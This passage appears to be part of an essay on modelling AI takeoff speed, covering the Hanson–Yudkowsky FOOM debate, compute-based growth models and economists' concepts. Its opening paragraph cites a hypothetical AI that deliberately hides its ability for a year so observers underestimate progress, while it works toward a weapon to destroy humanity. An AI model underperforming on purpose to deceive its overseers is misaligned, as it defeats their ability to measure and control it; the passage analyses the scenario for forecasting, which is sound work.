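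Christiano's separation is reasonable for someone asking how dangerous AI is, but less safe for someone measuring AI progress. Astral Codex Ten gives an example. Suppose an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it wants to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, which requires an IQ of 800. Its best plan is to pretend to be less able for a year. Observers would record a year of slow progress, and a modeller who used their data would underestimate the feedback loop.

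Nobody can measure what a future AI will want, which is a good reason to leave its aims out of the models. But the existing equations could include the slowdown from caution without any theory of aims. If a laboratory assigns half of its AI researchers to checking the work of the rest, and λ is 0.7, software improves at about 62% of the speed it otherwise would. If it assigns nine-tenths of them, the speed falls to about a fifth. Takeoff speed would then depend partly on the laboratory's choice.

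### Which abstractions are allowed?

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's whole approach relied on concepts Yudkowsky had invented. Hanson preferred the abstractions of growth theory and research policy, which hundreds of full-time researchers had tested against data for decades. On 4 December 2008, Yudkowsky replied that several different concepts can fit the same data.

He gave Moore's law as an example. Computing power could be growing simply with time. It could depend on investment in factories and research, which also grew exponentially but brought diminishing returns. Or it could depend on how much thinking researchers do, in which case faster-thinking researchers would make more progress in a year. All three descriptions fit the same history because human brains did not change, but they lead to very different predictions about what happens once the researchers are programs running on the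 chips.

Yudkowsky also criticised a theory from economics in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. With 100 ideas, there are 161,700 ways to combine three of them. This number matters to the theory only because it implies that there are always more ideas than people to explore them. Data that fit the theory therefore support that conclusion but are not evidence of how ideas arise. Hanson asked whether this made the field useless or merely imperfect, and Yudkowsky said he wasn't singling it out. He wanted to know how many new assumptions an economist could add to a standard model before it counted as untested.

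Economists tested the research-output law on human research, where spending, the number of researchers and total hours of thought usually rise together. Compute modellers then replaced human effort in the law with chips multiplied by software efficiency. Yudkowsky wanted Hanson to make this substitution, but nobody has tested it. The modellers follow Hanson in starting from growth economics and Yudkowsky in letting the researchers run on the technology they produce.

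The compute models' starting point in economics also helps to explain which questions they left out. An equation with one quantity of labour and one level of technology doesn't represent rival projects, or the difference between a clever worker and many ordinary ones. Modellers could add these, but they would be adding untested parts to a tested law. Byrnes, in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), argues that even the words "labour" and "capital" mislead people about advanced AI, because a system that could found and run companies would be made in a factory like a machine but find its own work like an entrepreneur. One commenter on the post thought that economists differed from Byrnes mainly because, like most academics, they doubted that superintelligence would arrive within a decade. If so, the disagreement comes more from their forecast than from their training in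 economics.

Modellers could borrow from economics without accepting Hanson's conclusions. On the same day as Yudkowsky's post, Hanson mocked "flatline or FOOM" by comparing it to a bad business plan. In his example, a firm studies many models of demand and finds that nearly all show either slow or explosive growth. It recommends the investment because the explosive cases are worth billions, even if their chance is only 0.1%. Hanson replied that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, and few nations or species have grown a thousandfold. Modellers who use the economists' equation also divide its outcomes into slow and explosive, depending on whether r is above 1, but the published estimates of r are close enough to 1 that the explosive cases should be given far more than a 0.1% chance.
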